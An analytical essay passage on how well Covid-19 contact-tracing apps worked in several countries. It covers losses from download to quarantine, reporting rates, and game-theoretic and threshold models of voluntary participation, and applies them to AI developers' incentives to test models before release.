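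Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app's 7 million warnings averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths over its whole first year. They could use only the modelling approach for this period because, by the spring of 2021, people were travelling more between districts, and immunity from vaccines and past infections was distorting the comparison between areas.

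That range is wide largely because it depends on guesses about behaviour. Kendall and colleagues assumed, based on little data, that a warned user cut risky contacts by 60% on average until mid-May 2021 and by 40% after that. They also assumed that everything else would have stayed the same without the app. But a government facing more cases might have locked down sooner. Some of the app's benefit would then have been fewer days of lockdown, and the app would have prevented fewer than the estimated million cases.

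There is firmer evidence that the app identified people at risk. Kendall and colleagues compared users who had recently received a warning with users who had not. The warned users' odds of testing positive were usually more than three times as high, and never less than 2.4 times as high. In May 2021, when the virus was rare, they were 77 times as high. This comparison can't show how many of the warned users already knew about their exposure, for instance because they lived with the infected person.

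### An experiment with pretend infections

In the summer of 2020, Spain tested its app, Radar COVID, in San Sebastián de La Gomera, a town of about 10,000 people in the Canary Islands (Rodríguez, Graña and colleagues, 2021, *A population-based controlled experiment assessing the epidemiological impact of digital contact tracing*). After a publicity campaign, researchers simulated four outbreaks by telling 349 volunteers that they counted as infected. Another 43 people became secondary cases in the simulation. Each could enter a code in the app to warn their contacts, and 64% did, nearly all of them within a day.

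By one estimate, at least 33% of the town's population adopted the app. The app stores did not record where people were when they downloaded it, so the estimate combines downloads that promoters witnessed, downloads by the island government and an assumed 2% who installed it unprompted.

At first the app found about 1.5 close contacts for each simulated case. On 15 July the researchers adjusted how it interpreted Bluetooth signals, and the average rose to 6.3. Human tracers in Spain were finding a median of about three per case at the time. In surveys and follow-up calls, between 23% and 39% of respondents thought their contact had been with a stranger. Human tracers would have had little chance of finding such contacts.

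The jump from 1.5 to 6.3 shows how much an app's settings can matter compared with its uptake. Since warnings per infected user grow only in line with uptake, the town would have needed uptake of well over 100% to get a fourfold rise from recruitment alone. Similarly, the NHS app would have needed to go from 28% to 81% uptake to match the 2.9-fold rise that came from its new settings. (More warnings are not automatically better ones. A looser setting also sends more people home who were never at much risk.)

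Only about 10% of the people who received a warning called the health service as instructed. Rodríguez and colleagues could not tell whether real users would behave the same way, since everyone knew the infections were simulated. With no real infections, the trial also could not measure cases averted. Although the paper's title describes a controlled experiment, there was no comparison town without the app. The trial showed that the technology could find contacts when a third of the population used it, over four weeks and with a lot of publicity.

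### Seventeen contacts in New South Wales

The least favourable evaluation comes from Australia. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* (Bannister-Tyrrell, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found only two studies of the effectiveness of digital tracing in the World Health Organization's Western Pacific Region. One was a small pilot in Singapore, and the other followed the Australian app, COVIDSafe, in New South Wales from May to November 2020.

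Unlike apps built on Google and Apple's system, COVIDSafe sent an infected user's list of contacts to a government database if the user consented, and health workers decided which of those people to call. The evaluation covered 619 people over 12 who had caught the virus in Australia, of whom 137 (22%) had used the app while infectious. In a national survey that June, 44% of adults said they had downloaded it.

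Most of the 137 contributed nothing to the search for contacts:

- Health workers opened the app data of 92 users. Most of the others had been in isolation for their whole infectious period, so there was no reason to look.
- For 60 of the 92, the app had recorded no contacts at all.
- The remaining 32 users had 205 suggested contacts between them. Health workers judged that 79 of these were real close contacts. The rest included neighbours in blocks of flats, diners in the restaurant next door and people waiting in separate cars for a Covid test.
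- Interviews and venue records had already identified 62 of the 79. That left 17 new contacts, who came from just four users.

Over the same six months, health workers found more than 25,300 close contacts without the app.

Low uptake explains much, but not all, of why COVIDSafe found so few contacts. Under the pairwise rule, a perfect app with 22% uptake would have found about 5% of all contacts, or some 1,200 people, but COVIDSafe found 79. The evaluators estimated that it detected only 15% of the close contacts who were likely to have the app, compared with the 80% that Elmokashfi and colleagues measured in Norway. Health workers reported that it recorded too few contacts on iPhones and worked badly unless the user kept it open on the screen.

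None of the 17 new contacts was infected, so the app prevented no known exposure of the public. Even a good app would be fairly likely to produce this result if it had found only 17 people. At the 6% attack rate from England and Wales, about one of the 17 would be infected on average, and there would be about a one in three chance that none were. The small number of contacts is stronger evidence against COVIDSafe than the absence of infections among them. Health workers also had to check by hand every contact the app suggested, and those the evaluators interviewed said the app added to their work without saving time. In New South Wales, at least, the app was almost certainly below its break-even level.

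### Were the apps alike and the surroundings different?

*Characterizing the role of human behavior in the effectiveness of contact-tracing applications* (Fosch, Aleta and Moreno, 2023) argues that the British and Australian apps had similar uptake and each alerted about three contacts per case, so their results probably differed because the outbreaks did. Australia's human tracers found about 40 contacts for each of the country's few cases, while England's, facing a huge outbreak, found about two per case.

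The figures for human tracers hold up. Those for the apps don't. Fosch and colleagues put Australian uptake at 33%, but 137 out of 619 is 22%. Their three contacts per case in Australia appears to come from dividing the 79 confirmed contacts by the 32 users who had any contacts to show. The British figure divides all warnings by all app users who tested positive. Using that method for both countries gives a different picture:

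| | England and Wales, October to December 2020 | New South Wales, May to November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 1,892,000 | 619 |
| Cases using the app | 560,000 (30%) | 137 (22%) |
| Contacts the app flagged, per case using it | about 3 | 1.5, or 0.6 after health workers' checks |
| Contacts human tracers found, per case | 1.8 (England only) | 41 |

Nobody checked the NHS app's warnings before they went out, so the fairest Australian figure for comparison may be the 1.5 contacts per infected user that Australia's app suggested before health workers checked them. The NHS app found twice as many contacts per infected user, and five times as many if we count only the Australian contacts that health workers accepted.

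Imagining the two apps swapped gives a rough idea of how much their surroundings mattered. In New South Wales, an app as sensitive as the NHS one would have flagged about 400 contacts of the 137 infected users. If a fifth of those had been new to health workers, as with COVIDSafe, and 6% of the new ones had been infected, the app would have found about five infected people in six months. In England and Wales, COVIDSafe would have found around 320,000 confirmed contacts instead of 1.7 million. On the modelling estimate, that would still have averted some 54,000 cases, but only if health workers could have checked more than 800,000 suggested contacts, which they very likely could not have done.

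Fosch and colleagues are right that the surroundings explain most of the difference, but the quality of the app mattered too. Australian tracers had missed 17 of the 79 contacts that the app confirmed, or about one in five. If that rate was typical, they missed nearly 7,000 contacts across the state, but it may well not be, since the 17 came from only four users. A better app with more users could have found a fair number of the missed contacts, although with so few cases in the state, not many of them would have been infected.

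A new safety measure is useful only if it catches what existing measures miss or catch too late. The pattern in Finland was the same as in New South Wales, but on a larger scale. According to Fosch and colleagues, most Finns who received a warning from the app had already heard from a human tracer, and only eight people said the warning had changed their behaviour.

An app could add more in England. Kendall and colleagues found that human tracers reached fewer contacts per case whenever case numbers rose, because the number of tracers was limited, while the app could handle any number of cases. Its warnings usually went out within four hours of a reported positive test. When Wymant and colleagues repeated part of their analysis, adjusting for how well each area's human tracers were doing, the app's apparent effect remained.

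England needed the app partly because of its own failures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* in November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry found that the UK had been unprepared to deliver a test and trace system when the pandemic began, and that people without good access to digital technology had trouble using the apps that came later. Even with a highly effective app, human tracers are still needed for people who can't use it.

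### How thin the evidence is

*The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* estimates that Canada's app averted as many as 10,894 infections and 101 deaths between March and July 2021. The estimate covers only the six provinces where people used the app most, and the researchers had to adapt existing methods because they had little data.

Reviews of the literature disagree about how much digital tracing helped. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a systematic review of studies from 2020 and 2021, credits digital tracing with reductions of more than 60% in the reproduction number of infections and in deaths. Both estimates for England and Wales are far lower, probably because 24 of the review's 37 studies were models, which often assume higher uptake and better compliance than most countries achieved. Bannister-Tyrrell and colleagues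 reviewed only data from real use. Of the 37 countries and areas in their region, 17 had introduced digital tracing, and the two effectiveness studies they found reported little or no benefit where the virus was rare. Nobody had measured whether apps that log visits to venues, the most common kind in the region, reduced transmission.

Privacy protections are one reason for the gaps in the evidence. The NHS app's records did not link a user's warning to a later test result, and the La Gomera researchers couldn't count how many people in the town had the app. These protections may have helped persuade people to use the apps, but they also made the apps' effects harder to measure.

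The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023) reviewed evidence from 34 countries, including academic papers, government documents and news reports. It says some apps worked, such as the NHS app, but found no basis for extending that result to other countries, even those with similar technology. South Africa and Canada, for example, had trouble with inaccurate Bluetooth readings and drained batteries. Apps that stored their data on a central server and did not use Google and Apple's system did worse. France's app had sent only 14 warnings by June 2020, after two million downloads.

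The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that governments had launched their apps without deciding what would count as success. There was little evidence on whether people stayed at home after a warning. The institute called on governments to evaluate what their apps had done. That will be difficult for some, because Estonia, France, Finland, Canada, India and Australia had already shut down their apps and deleted all the data. England and Wales also deleted the personal data, but the authorities there may keep the anonymous records for up to 20 years.

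## What is lost between installing an app and acting on it

Tracing apps protected fewer people than their download figures suggested because users dropped out at every step, from installing the app to staying home after a warning. Researchers have measured most of these losses, but rarely all in the same country.

### From download to positive test

Some people who say they would install a tracing app never do. Garrett, White and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, found widespread willingness to use such technology before COVIDSafe was released. Ten weeks after its launch, the app had 6.5 million downloads, about half the government's target.

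Others install an app but later stop using it. Finland's app, Koronavilkku, had the highest active use in the European Union and European Economic Area, according to *Evaluation of the Finnish Exposure Notification App "Koronavilkku"* (Kitowska, Pihlajamäki and colleagues, 2026). Active use peaked at 45% of the population in spring 2021 but was below 30% by early 2022, during the large Omicron wave. In a survey of 4,061 Finns in April 2022, a third had never used the app, a third still had it running and a third had stopped using it. Some of those who had stopped had only changed phones and not switched it on again.

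When an active user catches the virus, the app can't warn anybody until a test confirms the infection. Fosch and colleagues cite antibody studies suggesting that testing found 10% of infections in the first wave and 60 to 70% in later ones. Home tests later created another gap in Finland and Switzerland, where users needed a code that came with an official result. Someone who tested positive at home and didn't get an official test could not send warnings.

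Tests also came late. *COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium* (Proesmans, Hancart and colleagues, 2022) found that about five days passed between first symptoms and the start of contact tracing, four of them before the test. An app that sends alerts only after a positive result can shorten only the last of those days.

### Reporting a positive test

The reporting rates in this table run from 12% to 72%, but they are shares of different groups:

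| Place and period | Share who reported | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, September to December 2020 | 72% | App users who tested positive |
| Belgium, January to September 2021 | 43% | Interviewed cases who said they had installed the app |
| Switzerland, January to June 2021 | 40% | Estimated number of app users who tested positive |
| Switzerland, August to December 2021 | 18% | Same |
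| Switzerland, January to March 2022 | 21% | Same |
| Finland | 12% | Everyone who tested positive, with or without the app |

In the Finnish figure that Fosch and colleagues quote, 541 out of 4,557 cases reported. If 45% of the people infected were active users, as in the whole population at the app's peak, about 26% of infected users reported. The Finnish survey gives a similar result. Of 881 app users who had tested positive, about 30% received a code and 79% of those entered it, so 23 or 24% of infected users entered a code.

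The Belgian figure from Proesmans and colleagues is 34,651 out of 80,010, or 43%. It includes people who had installed the app and then stopped using it, which may be why it is lower than the 49% Geenen and colleagues found among Leuven students who had used the app in the previous week.

The Swiss figures come from Daniore, Nittas and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of the Swiss Digital Contact-Tracing App*. They had no count of infected users, so they estimated this number by multiplying the number of positive tests by the share of over-16s who used the app. If users were less likely than other people to catch the virus, the true reporting rates were higher than the table shows.

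Reporting also fell in England and Wales, to between 40% and 55% in later estimates that Geenen and colleagues cite. A reporting rate from an app's first few months is therefore likely to be higher than the rate over its whole life.

Many infected users had no chance to report. Finnish users entered 69% of the 94,280 codes that health workers issued, but about 70% of the infected users in the survey never got a code. (The paper's abstract mixes up these two figures.) At first, health workers issued every code by hand, and 22% of the people who received one waited three days or more. In Spain, the health ministry generated codes for regional authorities to pass on, but many users who asked for one never received it. Fosch and colleagues estimate that 6.7% of Spanish users were able to report an infection. In the La Gomera trial of the same app, 64% of users with a pretend infection reported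 it. Pretend infections are easier to report than real ones, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly tenfold difference.

In Switzerland in the first half of 2021, the number of codes issued equalled about 63% of the estimated number of infected users, and users entered 64% of the codes. By early 2022, the first figure had risen to 79%, but users entered only 27% of the codes. Daniore and colleagues suggest that automatic delivery of codes and declining acceptance of the app both contributed to the drop. Automatic delivery presumably sent more codes to people who had not asked for one.

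### Warnings that arrive too late

Even when an infected user reports, the warning may arrive too late to be useful. Ballouz, Menges and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Evaluation of the Exposure Notification Cascade*, studied pairs of infected people and their contacts in Zurich. In 135 pairs, the infected person had reported and the contact had the app. The app warned 79 of these contacts (59%), but a human tracer had already contacted 61 of them. The other 18 (13% of the 135) heard from the app first, and 14 of them took some recommended action, usually getting a test.

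This study is a hard test for an app because it included only contacts whom human tracers had found, which left out strangers whom only the app would have reached.

In Leuven, the app warned contacts 1.2 days after a student's test result, while human tracers took 2.3 days. Students who reported did so about five hours after their result on average, so the app's warnings still lagged well behind their reports. Geenen and colleagues suggest that contacts' phones may have been slow to fetch the new codes, and that some students may have reported only after an interviewer asked them about it.

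### Staying at home

Compliance with quarantine is the hardest step to measure. British surveys found that only 11% of people in quarantine followed the rules properly, though 65% had intended to. Another survey found adherence above 80%, which Wymant and colleagues thought might be closer to the behaviour of app users. They assumed that quarantine was 61% effective, a figure that lies between these adherence rates but has no direct measurement to support it.

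Of the 644 survey respondents in Finland who had received a warning, 16% said they had made no effort to avoid social contact afterwards, and 34% had kept running errands as before. Not everyone who followed the advice changed their behaviour because of it. Someone who was already working from home and seeing nobody could comply fully without preventing any infections. Kitowska and colleagues found signs that warnings made partly careful people more careful, but little change among people who had been ignoring the guidance.

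### What is left at the end

Multiplying the rates for England and Wales gives the share of encounters in which both people have the app, the infected one reports, and the other stays at home:

0.28 × 0.28 × 0.72 × 0.61 = 0.034, or 3.4%

This calculation assumes that phones detect every contact and that testing finds every infection. If phones detect 80% of contacts and testing finds 65% of infections, only 1.8% of encounters are left. (The app could still prevent between an eighth and a quarter of cases, partly because of compounding.)

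The next table changes one rate at a time, starting from the 3.4%:

| Change | Encounters protected |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4% |
| Reporting rises from 72% to 95% | 4.5% |
| Quarantine becomes 81% effective instead of 61% | 4.6% |
| Uptake doubles from 28% to 56% | 13.8% |

Doubling uptake quadruples the protection, as the pairwise rule implies. Raising reporting to 95% increases protection by about a third, as much as 4 more percentage points of uptake would. But doubling uptake would have required another 16.5 million users, while changing the app's consent screen might have been enough to raise reporting.

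Where reporting is very low, improving it can increase protection more than doubling uptake would. Raising Switzerland's reporting rate from 21% to 95% would multiply protection by 4.5.

### Two simulations with imperfect users

The multiplication above uses a fixed uptake, but people install and delete apps as an epidemic grows and shrinks. Fosch and colleagues included this behavior in a simulation of 10,000 people, with contact patterns based on surveys, an R of 3 and no masks or distancing. Most people in the simulation install the app when cases reach a level that worries them and delete it when cases fall below that level. At least 30% never install it. The researchers varied the case level that prompts people to install the app, the maximum uptake and the share of infected users who report, and ran each simulation 1,000 times.

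In one study, the effect of a tracing app depended on how early people installed it as well as how many eventually did. Even when more than half the population was willing to use the app, it cut the epidemic's peak by a fifth or more only if people typically installed it before weekly cases reached 400 per 100,000. If they waited until about 1,300 per 100,000, the app hardly lowered the peak.

In the model, with 50% uptake from the start, more than 30% of infected users also had to report for the app to cut the peak by a fifth. When fewer than 20% reported, adding users made little difference. Switzerland's later reporting rates were around that level, so recruiting more users there might have achieved little unless reporting also rose. The real requirements are probably higher, because the model assumes that everyone who gets a warning quarantines immediately.

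*Impact of Digital Contact Tracing and Other Nonpharmaceutical Interventions on Pandemic Control* (Lopera Gonzalez, Köber and colleagues, 2026) simulates daily life in more detail, but for only 1,000 people. Its model moves each person between home, office, bus, restaurant and bar in five-minute steps, and people become infected once they have breathed in enough virus, from one contact or several. Human tracers work alongside the app. The researchers varied how many people used the app, notified others and followed its advice, and ran each combination 50 times. When half the population used the app and the rates of notifying others and following advice were both 70%, the app reduced total infections by about 43%, to 38% of the population. When all three rates were 100%, only 4% of the population caught the virus.

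Lopera Gonzalez and colleagues concluded that a campaign should first promote adoption, then notifying others, and then following advice. In their model, when few people used the app, results stayed far from the best possible, however well those users behaved. This fits the arithmetic above, in which uptake counts twice.

The rest of the ranking is less secure. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, following advice ranks first for most outcomes, including hospital admissions, and adoption ranks first only for total infections. The model also exaggerates the value of notifying people through the app, because simulated people who don't do so don't tell friends or human tracers about their contacts either.

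The simulation also showed that improving one behaviour did not always improve the outcome. Lopera Gonzalez and colleagues warn that the public could lose faith in an app if results get worse while participation rises. Some of this unevenness may be due to chance, since outbreaks in such a small population vary a lot. With half the population using the app and 70% doing each of the other two things, the middle half of the runs ended with between 26% and 45% of people infected.

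### Fewer steps for the user

Loading test results into the app automatically can raise reporting. The NHS app did this for tests that users had booked through it, so they only had to agree to the warnings. This probably helped England and Wales reach 72%. Some parts of Finland began to issue codes automatically in June 2021, but the country lacked the connections between laboratory systems and the app to do so everywhere. Fosch and colleagues propose that health authorities activate the warnings themselves once a user consents. None of these changes helps with home tests, which leave no official result to upload.

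Apps could also ask for consent when people install them instead of after they test positive. Warnings would then go out unless the user opted out. Wymant and colleagues assumed that this would raise reporting from 72% to 95%, and projected 6.6% fewer cases in November and December 2020, with a range of 2.5 to 11%. They projected a similar reduction, 6.8%, from making quarantine 20 percentage points more effective.

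The projection assumes that advance consent wouldn't put anybody off using the app. By the multiplication rule, the NHS app could have lost 13% of its users, taking uptake from 28% to about 24%, before the loss cancelled out the gain in reporting. With Switzerland's 21% reporting rate, an app could lose about half its users before that happened. Geenen and colleagues also thought the gain might outweigh any loss of users or reluctance to get tested, but nobody has tried advance consent on a national app and measured the result.

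The NHS app's 21 million downloads equalled 35% of the population. If that figure were treated as uptake and every later step were assumed to work, the app would be expected to protect 12% of encounters, more than three times the 3.4% calculated above. Sign-up counts generally overstate protection, whether they count app downloads or AI companies that have signed a safety promise, and the error grows with each further step that somebody has to carry out.

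## Why people and firms hold back, and when joining spreads

People who stay out of a voluntary safety measure may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by staying out whatever the others do, or in an assurance game, where each does better by joining once enough others have joined. A remedy that works in one can fail in the other, and a tracing app involves both.

### Two games in one app

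Suppose Alice and Bob each catch the virus once over a winter, at different times. Whoever reports a positive test loses 1 point for the effort and embarrassment, and the other person gains 3 points from the warning. The first number in each cell is Alice's total, and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob reports | Bob keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Alice keeps quiet | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

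Whatever Bob does, Alice gets 1 more by keeping quiet. The same is true for Bob, so both keep quiet and get 0, when they could have had 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that left the two neighbours without a radio station.

Installing the app is a different decision. Suppose it also costs 1 and is worth 3, but only if both of them have it.

| | Bob installs | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
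| Alice installs | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Alice doesn't | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Someone who stays out while the other installs now gets nothing instead of 3. Alice therefore does best to install if Bob does, and to stay out if he doesn't. This is an assurance game, in which both installing and both staying out are stable outcomes.

In a large population, the chance that the other person in an encounter has the app equals its uptake, p. Installing is then worth 3p − 1 to Alice, which is positive once uptake passes a third. That is the tipping point in this example. (Alice benefits from a lower level of infection whether or not she installs, so that doesn't affect her choice.)

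In the assurance game, Alice will install if she has good reason to expect that others will. Nobody has to pay or punish her, and once most people have joined, she has no reason to leave. In the dilemma, learning that Bob will report gives her no reason to report too. The payoffs have to change, for example through a reward or penalty worth more than 1, or a default that makes reporting effortless.

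Concern for other people also changes the payoffs. Alice will report if she values a benefit to Bob at more than a third of what it is worth to him. In the NHS app's first three months, 72% of infected users reported, so many of them probably cared about their contacts this much or found reporting very easy.

### A hundred people with different thresholds

People differ in how much they value an app and how much they mind using it, so they need different levels of uptake before they join. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must join before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. In the app example, Alice's threshold is 33%. If privacy worries raised her cost to 2, her threshold would be 67%, and if her cost were more than 3, she would never join.

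Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter, even though the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the new one as "solid citizens" with a lone troublemaker among them. He warned that nobody can safely infer what individuals want from what the group ends up doing, so a measure with very few participants may be one that most people would gladly join.

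The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share who have joined by time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less. Participation stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. Solving his equation with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points shows that participation stalls at about 4%. With a standard deviation of 13 points, everybody joins, because the wider spread includes a few more people who will join when hardly anyone else has.

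The economist Thomas Schelling worked on similar models at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that the same population may be able to settle at more than one level of participation.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, and this can restart a stalled cascade. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each simulated person a small chance of joining too early or dropping out. In one version, somebody with a threshold of 2% has a 45% chance of joining when only 1% have joined, instead of no chance. A single missing person then rarely stops the cascade. Even in groups with nobody willing to go first, a cascade sometimes started by accident.

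Macy and Evtushenko found that these effects were much stronger in larger groups. A single gap in the thresholds is therefore unlikely to make a national app with millions of potential users fail, but it could easily stop a safeguard from spreading among ten AI developers. If one developer will adopt a costly safeguard alone, but every other developer will adopt it only after at least two others have, only the first will adopt it.

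### An experiment with a tipping point of about 25%

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority could change a whole group's behaviour. The researchers divided 194 people among ten online groups. In each round, randomly paired members each typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know the size of the group.

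Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, the new name didn't catch on, and on average only 6% of the other members were using it at the end. In the five where confederates made up 25 to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others switched. One group where the new name caught on had only one more confederate than a group where it didn't.

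A quarter of a group can change what the rest do because people have short memories. In Centola and colleagues' model, a player uses whichever name would have matched more of their last 12 or so partners. The chance that confederates made up more than half of a player's last 12 partners is about 1.4% if they are 25% of the group, and less than 0.1% if they are 15%. Each player who switches makes others more likely to switch, so a few early switches can start a cascade. If players in the model have longer memories, the minority must be larger, though still well under half. Centola and colleagues state that 25% is not a universal figure.

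There are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to safety measures that require a sacrifice. The two names were equally good, so players gave up nothing by switching once the others had. A developer that delays a product gives something up even if all its rivals delay too. In a prisoner's dilemma, no committed minority is large enough to bring the others in, because each of them still does better by staying out. In the app example, which is an assurance game, a committed 25% would not be enough, because everyone else is waiting for 33% to join.

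The confederates also put pressure on the others, because any player who met one and used the old name lost money. Non-users of a tracing app face no such penalty when they meet a user, and most people never find out whether a stranger on the bus had the app.

Uptake of the NHS app shows no sign of a tipping point near a quarter. *One year of digital contact tracing* (Al-Haboubi, Exley and colleagues, 2023) surveyed smartphone owners in England and Wales seven times in the year after the launch. The share who had the app installed stayed between 47% and 52%, and most people who ever installed it did so within about four weeks. If each new user had attracted others, the share should have kept climbing. There could still be a tipping point at some higher level that uptake never reached.

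### What people said they would do

Before the apps existed, most people surveyed said they would use one. Altmann, Milsom and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,995 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States in March and April 2020 for *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, and 75% said they would definitely or probably install an app. Science Focus reported a UK figure of just over 73% in *Contact tracing app could stop spread if 80 per cent use it*, from a survey by economists working with the Oxford modellers.

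By the end of the year, 28% of people in England and Wales regularly used the app. Comparing this with the 73% who had said they would install it overstates how many did not follow through, because the 28% is a share of the whole population, including children and people without a suitable phone. Among the adult smartphone owners whom Al-Haboubi and colleagues surveyed, about half had the app. On that basis, roughly one in three of those who said they would install it did not. Some of those who did install it did not use it fully.

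Other surveys found less willingness to use an app. In *Belief of having had unconfirmed Covid-19 infection reduces willingness to participate* (Bachtiger, Adamson and colleagues, 2020), 60% of 12,434 people with an online NHS patient record were willing to take part in app-based tracing. In *To Use or Not to Use a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (Jones and Thompson, 2021), 56% of respondents in Wales intended to use an app. The five-country survey's figure may be higher partly because Altmann and colleagues kept only people who passed a comprehension test on the app's description. Four in ten of those who agreed to take the survey did not get past the test, and they may have been less interested in apps.

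Estimates of uptake also depend on how people are asked. In *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2020) had 900 Dutch people choose repeatedly between two imaginary apps and no app. From these choices they predicted that 64% of the population would adopt a realistic app. Only 43% of the same people agreed with the plain statement that they would use an app if one became available. Downloads of the real Dutch app equalled about 26% of the population, so the answers to the plain statement were closer to actual uptake. Uptake predicted from the choices ranged from 59% for the worst app to 66% for the best, which suggests that design would make little difference.

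### Why people refused

Dowthwaite, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, surveyed 1,001 people in the UK in December 2020, when the app was almost three months old. Of those who had heard of it, 51% had it, 27% did not intend to download it and 8% had deleted it. The other 13% still intended to download it. They had no objection to overcome and had simply not got round to it. Respondents who had refused or deleted the app could choose several reasons:

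| Reason | Did not intend to download (264 people) | Had deleted it (81 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to be tracked | 40% | 27% |
| Did not think it would be effective | 30% | 35% |
| Did not trust the people who built it | 27% | 17% |
| It did not work on their phone | 11% | 17% |
| Had no smartphone | 10% | – |
| Did not want to be told to self-isolate | 6% | 11% |

Privacy was the main concern among people who never wanted the app, even though its design kept the government from seeing who had met whom. Many people either did not know this or did not believe it. Of the respondents who answered a question about how the app worked, only a fifth knew that it sent warnings automatically. Better privacy protection would not have reassured the others unless they also trusted someone's explanation of it.

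Trust in government appears in most of this research. In the five-country survey, people who completely trusted their government were 26 percentage points more likely to say they would install an app than people with no trust in it, after adjusting for differences such as age and country. The local death rate made little difference. Sujarwoto and Maharani (2023, *Facilitators and barriers to the adoption of mHealth apps*) reviewed 27 studies and found that concern about privacy and security was the main barrier. Trust, a sense of personal risk and a belief in the app's benefits were all associated with higher adoption.

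Doubt that others would join is harder to measure, because Dowthwaite and colleagues did not offer it as an answer. Some of the 30% who thought the app would not be effective may have meant that too few people would use it, but others may have doubted the technology. The reasons for joining suggest other people's choices played a small part. Among those still planning to download the app, 66% wanted to help the NHS, and only 9% said they would do it because everyone else was.

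But people are not always aware of such influence or willing to admit it. Six of the studies that Sujarwoto and Maharani reviewed linked adoption to a feeling that society expected it. The figure of 6% for people who said they didn't want to be told to isolate may also be too low, since this is awkward to admit. In the surveys by Al-Haboubi and colleagues, the share of non-users who gave that reason rose from 6.5% to 13% over the year, while the share worried about privacy fell from 40% to 24%.

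### Support fell while installation held steady

The longest series of surveys on the NHS app comes from the same research group. In *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* (January 2026), Exley, Boadu and colleagues followed smartphone owners, with and without the app, through eight surveys from October 2020 to December 2021. The first survey had 2,023 respondents, and another 1,198 people joined in July 2021.

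The share who supported the app fell from 56% to 29%. Much of the fall came between mid-October and mid-November 2020, when support dropped from 56% to 40% and the share who were "completely supportive" dropped from 36% to 21%. In that month the country went into a second lockdown, and the press reported that users were getting alerts that then disappeared. Support recovered slightly over the winter before falling again, and by July 2021 opponents outnumbered supporters. Most of the decline had happened before that month's "pingdemic", when the app told very large numbers of people to isolate.

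People with little trust in the government's ability to control the virus were much less likely to support the app. Exley and colleagues suggest that distrust may explain why support declined. Distrust probably explains who supported the app better than it explains the decline, since trust rose and fell over the period while support mostly fell. About four in ten of the original respondents had dropped out by the last survey, and some people may have been judging tracing apps in general.

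The share of people with the app installed hardly changed while support for it collapsed. Installing and deleting an app both take a decision, and many people seem to have made neither, so the installed share is a poor measure of support. Someone who has lost faith in the app but still has it may well ignore a warning or decline to report.

### Dilemma or assurance game for AI developers?

A developer that tests a model for three more months before releasing it pays for staff and computing power while earning nothing from the model. It may also lose customers to a rival that releases at once. Most of the benefit goes to members of the public who would otherwise have been harmed, many of whom are not the developer's customers. The developer also benefits by avoiding lawsuits and a loss of trust, and its rivals benefit because a disaster could lead to public anger and strict laws for the whole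 industry.

The type of game depends on how much of the harm would fall on the developers themselves. Suppose there are two developers, and testing costs each of them 1. A developer that tests alone also loses customers worth 2 to its rival. One untested release is enough to cause a disaster, and a second makes it no worse. The table compares a disaster that would cost each developer 2 with one that would cost each 6.

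| | Disaster costs each developer 2 | Disaster costs each developer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | −1 each | −1 each |
| Only one tests | Tester −5, rival 0 | Tester −9, rival −4 |
| Neither tests | −2 each | −6 each |

With a loss of 2, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Releasing at once gets a developer 0 instead of −1 if its rival tests, and −2 instead of −5 if its rival doesn't. With a loss of 6, they are in an assurance game. If its rival tests, a developer does better to test as well (−1 instead of −4), but if its rival releases, it does better to release (−6 instead of −9). The game changes at a loss of 3, which is the cost of testing plus the value of the customers a developer could win by releasing first. This calculation leaves out harm to the public, so the developers could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if a disaster would be ruinous for everyone else.

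The argument for calling the race a dilemma is that developers have much to gain and their losses are limited. If being first were worth 10 in customers instead of 2, each developer would have to lose more than 11 in a disaster before testing together became its best choice. A company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, however much damage it does. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list pressure to release before adequate testing among the things that make every AI risk worse. They also list corporate indifference, meaning that companies accept known risks when profits are at stake. In the example above, an indifferent company would count its own loss from a disaster as small.

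The case for an assurance game is strongest for the worst dangers. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that nobody could control, would threaten developers' own staff and families, and no market share would make up for that. A developer that believed this would rather be careful along with its rivals than win the race. It might still release early if it expected its rivals to do so, because the disaster would come anyway. Anthropic's argument that safety is a collective action problem fits this reading, as do other developers' commitments that depend on what competitors do.

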